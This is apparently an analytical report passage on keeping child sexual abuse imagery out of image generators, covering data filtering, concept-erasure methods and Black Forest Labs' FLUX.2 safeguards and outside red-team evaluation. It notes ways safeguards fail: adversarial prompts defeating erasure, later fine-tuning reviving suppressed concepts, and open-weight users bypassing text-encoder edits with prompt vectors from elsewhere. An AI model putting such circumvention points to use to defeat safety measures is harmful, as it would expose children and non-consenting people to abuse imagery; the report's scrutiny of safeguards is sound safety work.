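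Some of the harm came from detectors wrongly flagging pictures without children. The team trained two more models with detectors that made fewer of these mistakes but missed slightly more children. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked older and women no longer looked more like paintings. On CC3M, however, the new filter led to fewer playgrounds and more painted mothers, which the stricter filter had not done. It is unclear why a milder filter would do this, and with only 50 pictures per concept, some of these differences may be due to chance.

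### Erasing "child" from a finished model

A developer could instead try to erase "child" after training. *On the Limitations of Concept Unlearning as a Mitigation Strategy* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton University, tests this with ESD, UCE and negative prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. On both versions, all three methods were significantly less effective at removing concepts such as "child" than at removing ordinary objects, and they did worse with more detailed prompts.

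This fits how UCE works, since it acts on listed words, while children can appear in images whose prompts use many other words for them or none at all. ESD had similar trouble with broad themes such as horror. The thesis compares erasing "child" with erasing other concepts, not with training on filtered data, so it doesn't show which approach leaves fewer pictures of children.

Kale and colleagues consider current erasure methods too weak for this purpose, because they give only probable results and adversarial prompts can defeat them. They ask for exact unlearning, which would guarantee that abuse images in the training data had no effect on the finished model. A model with that guarantee could still combine children and sexual content that it had learned from separate, legal pictures. They therefore also call for models that can't combine chosen concepts, which would let a developer keep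 images of both playgrounds and adult nudity in the training data. They point out that most research on how models represent concepts has dealt with classifiers and text, and little of it with image generation.

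## FLUX.2: filtering and targeted fine-tuning in one released model

Black Forest Labs both filtered the training data and edited the finished models for FLUX.2, a family of open-weight models whose first member came out in November 2025. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes these safeguards and reports the results of an outside firm's attempts to defeat them.

The test covered child sexual abuse material and sexual pictures of real people who haven't consented to them. Most research on concept erasure instead targets nudity in general.

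### What the company did before release

Black Forest Labs removed several categories of nude and pornographic pictures from the training data, along with known images of child sexual abuse. It finds the known images with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. According to the charity's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025), members can use a list of more than 2.7 million hashes (digital fingerprints of images already known to show abuse). A hash can't identify an image that nobody has reported yet, so the broader nudity filter has to catch unreported images.

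The company says it filters training data to make the model less likely to reproduce harmful content from that data and less able to combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. Like Stability AI, it describes removing sexual pictures rather than pictures of children.

FLUX.2 went through several rounds of fine-tuning after its main training to suppress certain concepts. The model can edit uploaded pictures as well as generate new ones, so the fine-tuning had to cover both uses. Editing may be the greater danger for people who haven't consented, because a user can upload an ordinary photograph of the victim and doesn't need a model that has learned the person's face.

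Black Forest Labs hired a testing firm, Cinder, to look for failures in early, intermediate and final checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during development. It then used the findings for further fine-tuning, according to its model card, *FLUX.2-dev*. The procedure resembles AdvUnlearn's adversarial training, except that an outside firm searched for the failures.

Cinder's labellers also noted how the model avoided an unsafe request, whether by ignoring the prompt, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it. Black Forest Labs used these notes to refine the fine-tuning, but it doesn't say which of these responses it wanted.

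### The February 2026 evaluation

Black Forest Labs published results on 24 February 2026 for five models: FLUX.2 [dev], with 32 billion parameters, and four smaller [klein] models, with 4 to 9 billion. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some with uploaded pictures, and people judged the output. To count as a sexual picture of a real person, an image had to show someone undressed who was still identifiable. For child abuse material, the labellers considered apparent age, nudity anywhere in the frame and other sexual or abusive features. An automatic nudity detector such as NudeNet can't make these judgements.

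The company reports three main results:

- Fine-tuning reduced "vulnerabilities" by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier checkpoints.
- The five released models had less than a tenth as many as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.
- Filters on prompts and pictures could stop nearly all the remaining failures.

The [klein] models did best. They are also the ones that the company expects most people to run on their own computers.

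### What the figures can show

The first result measures what fine-tuning added to a model whose training data the company had already filtered, not how much the filtering achieved. Suppose a model trained on unfiltered data would fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, filtering lowers that to 60, and fine-tuning lowers it to 6. The company would report a 90 percent reduction, and it would report the same figure if filtering had achieved nothing and fine-tuning had lowered the count from 100 to 10. Measuring the effect of filtering would require a version of FLUX.2 trained on unfiltered data, and the company describes no such model.

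The starting point is also unclear. Some of the "earlier checkpoints" may already have gone through a round of fine-tuning, in which case the figures understate fine-tuning's full effect. The [klein] models were also distilled (trained to imitate a larger or slower model), which could have changed their failure rate.

At the low end of the range from 77 to 98 percent, 23 percent of the failures remain, more than ten times the 2 percent that remain at the high end. If an earlier checkpoint failed on one attempt in ten, a user would need about 30 attempts for a 95 percent chance of causing at least one failure. The user would need about 130 attempts after a 77 percent reduction and about 1,500 after a 98 percent reduction.

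The company published no absolute failure rates. Its chart only compares each model with the worst one in the test, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. As a hypothetical example, if Hunyuan failed on half the prompts, a model with a tenth as many failures would fail on 1 in 20. If Hunyuan failed on 2 percent, the same model would fail on 1 in 500. The model would be easy to misuse by trial and error in the first case, and much harder in the second.

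It is also unclear how many prompts each model was tested on. If Cinder had split the 3,800 prompts evenly among ten models, each would have received 380. A model with a 1 percent failure rate would then fail about four times on average, but could easily fail two or seven times by chance. A tenfold difference between models could still be visible despite this variation, but a ranking of the safest models might be unreliable.

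The comparison with other developers' models has a less obvious bias. Cinder's earlier findings had guided the fine-tuning of FLUX.2 before Black Forest Labs had Cinder run the same evaluation on the rival models. FLUX.2 had therefore been tuned for this kind of test, and its rivals presumably hadn't. Safe-CLIP likewise did much better on captions like those in its training data than on I2P. Black Forest Labs also chose the test and had a commercial interest in the result. An independent team using new kinds of request might find a smaller gap between FLUX.2 and its rivals.

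Even so, familiarity alone can't easily explain a tenfold difference. The test also used human judges, uploaded pictures and deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards, which made it more demanding than academic tests often are. The result is fairly good evidence that the released FLUX.2 models, used unaltered, are harder to misuse for these two purposes than the other models Cinder tested. It doesn't cover violence, horror or consensual adult nudity.

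The evaluation also doesn't measure damage to harmless pictures. FLUX.2 does well on the Elo ratings the company reports, which rank models by how often people prefer their pictures. But those ratings would hardly change if the model had become worse at drawing swimmers or mothers with babies, the kind of loss that Creţu and colleagues found.

Legal limits on generating abuse images would make the test hard for other researchers to repeat. An independent team would need to know the legal arrangements under which Cinder worked, and Black Forest Labs doesn't describe them.

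### Fine-tuning by users

Neither Black Forest Labs nor Cinder measured whether the safeguards survive further training, as Black Forest Labs acknowledges. The company expects that removing the safeguards will take more skill, data and computing power than it would with other models. It also relies partly on sites where developers share models, such as Hugging Face, to take down harmful versions.

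That expectation is plausible for someone who wants to teach the model pornography from scratch. It is less reassuring about unsafe content returning by accident, since in earlier experiments harmless fine-tuning often revived erased concepts and removed much of the benefit of filtering. Neither result comes from a model that combined the two approaches, so the suppression in FLUX.2 could be more durable than either suggests.

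Many people train these models further. Hugging Face lists 65 adapters (small additions such as LoRA modules) and 26 fine-tuned versions of FLUX.2 [dev]. Black Forest Labs also encourages further training. Its *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* describes a 4-billion-parameter model as ideal for fine-tuning on limited hardware, and the model fits on a consumer graphics card with about 13 gigabytes of memory.

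Anyone who uses [dev] or the [klein] models with 9 billion parameters must add filters or review pictures by hand, and the company says it may check known deployers of [dev] at random. It only encourages filters for the 4-billion models, which are the most open to modification and have a permissive licence that allows commercial use. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b* also advises users to add content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls. The finding that filters stop nearly all remaining failures therefore applies only where someone runs them.

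### What remains undisclosed

Black Forest Labs doesn't reveal which weights it fine-tuned, what loss it used, how many pictures the fine-tuning needed or what it cost. It also doesn't give the nudity filter's threshold or the number of pictures removed. The European Open Source AI Index, which records how open AI models are, found no training code, hardware information, research paper or list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev].

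Stability AI named the classifier, the threshold and the computing time it used to filter the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. This let others examine the filter, but it was outside researchers who tested what the filter achieved. For FLUX.2, outsiders have a test result and can test the finished model themselves, but they can't learn from either whether Black Forest Labs used something like ESD, SafeGen or an unpublished method.

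Fine-tuning against requests that start from an uploaded picture probably changed the denoiser as well as the text encoder, because the text encoder never processes the picture.

### Erasing concepts from a transformer denoiser

Most published erasure methods assume a U-Net with separate cross-attention and self-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX have no such division. As Farashah and colleagues explain, the prompt enters these transformers through joint self-attention. Each layer places the prompt's vectors and the picture's vectors in one sequence and computes

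$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_{\text{text}};\,Q_{\text{image}}]\,[K_{\text{text}};\,K_{\text{image}}]^T}{\sqrt d}\right)[V_{\text{text}};\,V_{\text{image}}]$$

The semicolon means one list follows the other. An image patch now divides its attention among the words and all the other patches, and the words also receive information from the image.

This changes the effect of suppressing a word. Suppose a patch gives a share of 0.3 to "nude", 0.1 to the other words and 0.6 to other patches. If an edit like MACE's reduces the share for "nude" to zero, the other words' share rises to about 0.14 and the patches' share to about 0.86. Most of the freed share therefore goes to other patches, which may already contain the beginnings of a nude figure, whereas in cross-attention all of it would go to the other words.

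UCE has a different problem because its formula requires a fixed vector for each concept. In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer receives the same vectors from the text encoder, but a joint-attention transformer updates the text vectors in each layer. By the second layer, the vector for "nudity" depends on the other words and on the partly formed picture. A developer could apply the formula to the first layer only, or use average vectors recorded while the model makes sample pictures, but neither would give an exact solution for the whole denoiser.

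ESD's training target carries over more easily, with velocities in place of noise predictions, but the choice between ESD-x and ESD-u doesn't. In joint attention, the same layers process the prompt and relate parts of the picture to one another. Some layers keep separate matrices for text and picture, so a developer could still train only one set. Most layers in FLUX.1 use the same matrices for both, so even that isn't possible there.

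Distillation adds another obstacle. Guidance distillation trained FLUX.2 [dev] to produce in one prediction what classifier-free guidance normally computes from two. ESD's target depends on the difference between a prediction with the concept's name and one without it, and in a distilled model both may already include the effect of guidance. Erasing the concept before distilling the model would probably be simpler. The 4-billion-parameter [klein] base model, which the company didn't distil in this way, should be easier to edit with published methods.

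Farashah and colleagues report that earlier work on these transformers fine-tuned the attention layers, which ties each method to one architecture. TEA avoids this problem by changing only the text encoder. But when the weights are open, a user can supply prompt vectors from another source. The sample code for FLUX.2 [dev] already does this to save memory, loading the model without a text encoder and fetching the vectors from a remote server.

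### FLUX 3 and other developers

FLUX 3 came out in July 2026. The company trained it on images, video and audio together and lists no earlier model as its starting point, so the suppression fine-tuned into FLUX.2 didn't carry over through the weights. The February results therefore don't apply to FLUX 3.

Black Forest Labs continued to filter training data for FLUX 3. Its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a form that EU law requires, lists "safety-filtered" pictures and video among the model's training data. The data also include pictures made by FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. FLUX.2 rarely generates what its developer suppressed, so its pictures should add little unsafe content. However, the models in *No Safe Dose* still produced unsafe pictures after training on filtered synthetic data.

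The evidence that fine-tuning continued is more general. The form covers only data, so it wouldn't normally mention a later attempt to suppress concepts. It does list safety research as one purpose of the company's synthetic data, and Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) includes developing and testing safety measures among the uses of its datasets. Before its August 2026 revision, Black Forest Labs' *Responsible AI Development Policy* committed the company to the same sequence as for FLUX.2: filter the data, test the trained model, then reduce unsafe behaviour through further training. FLUX 3 therefore probably went through both filtering and fine-tuning, but a policy is weaker evidence than a test of the model.

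Customisation has become easier. In October, Black Forest Labs announced an open-weight model with 5.6 billion parameters (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). It includes a base version for fine-tuning, which popular tools could train with LoRA from the first day. One version runs on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. The company also offers businesses its weights to fine-tune on their own data (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026). Whether suppression lasts through later training, which the February evaluation did not measure, matters more for these models than it did for FLUX.2.

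Cinder's comparison gives relative failure rates for other open-weight developers, but doesn't show how Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance filtered their data or fine-tuned their models. A low rank could mean that a developer used no safeguards, or that it used some that failed. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, criticises publicly supporting child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures are in use or how well they work. Black Forest Labs has gone further by naming its measures and publishing a test, but it hasn't published the absolute rates and technical details others would need to judge how well each measure works.
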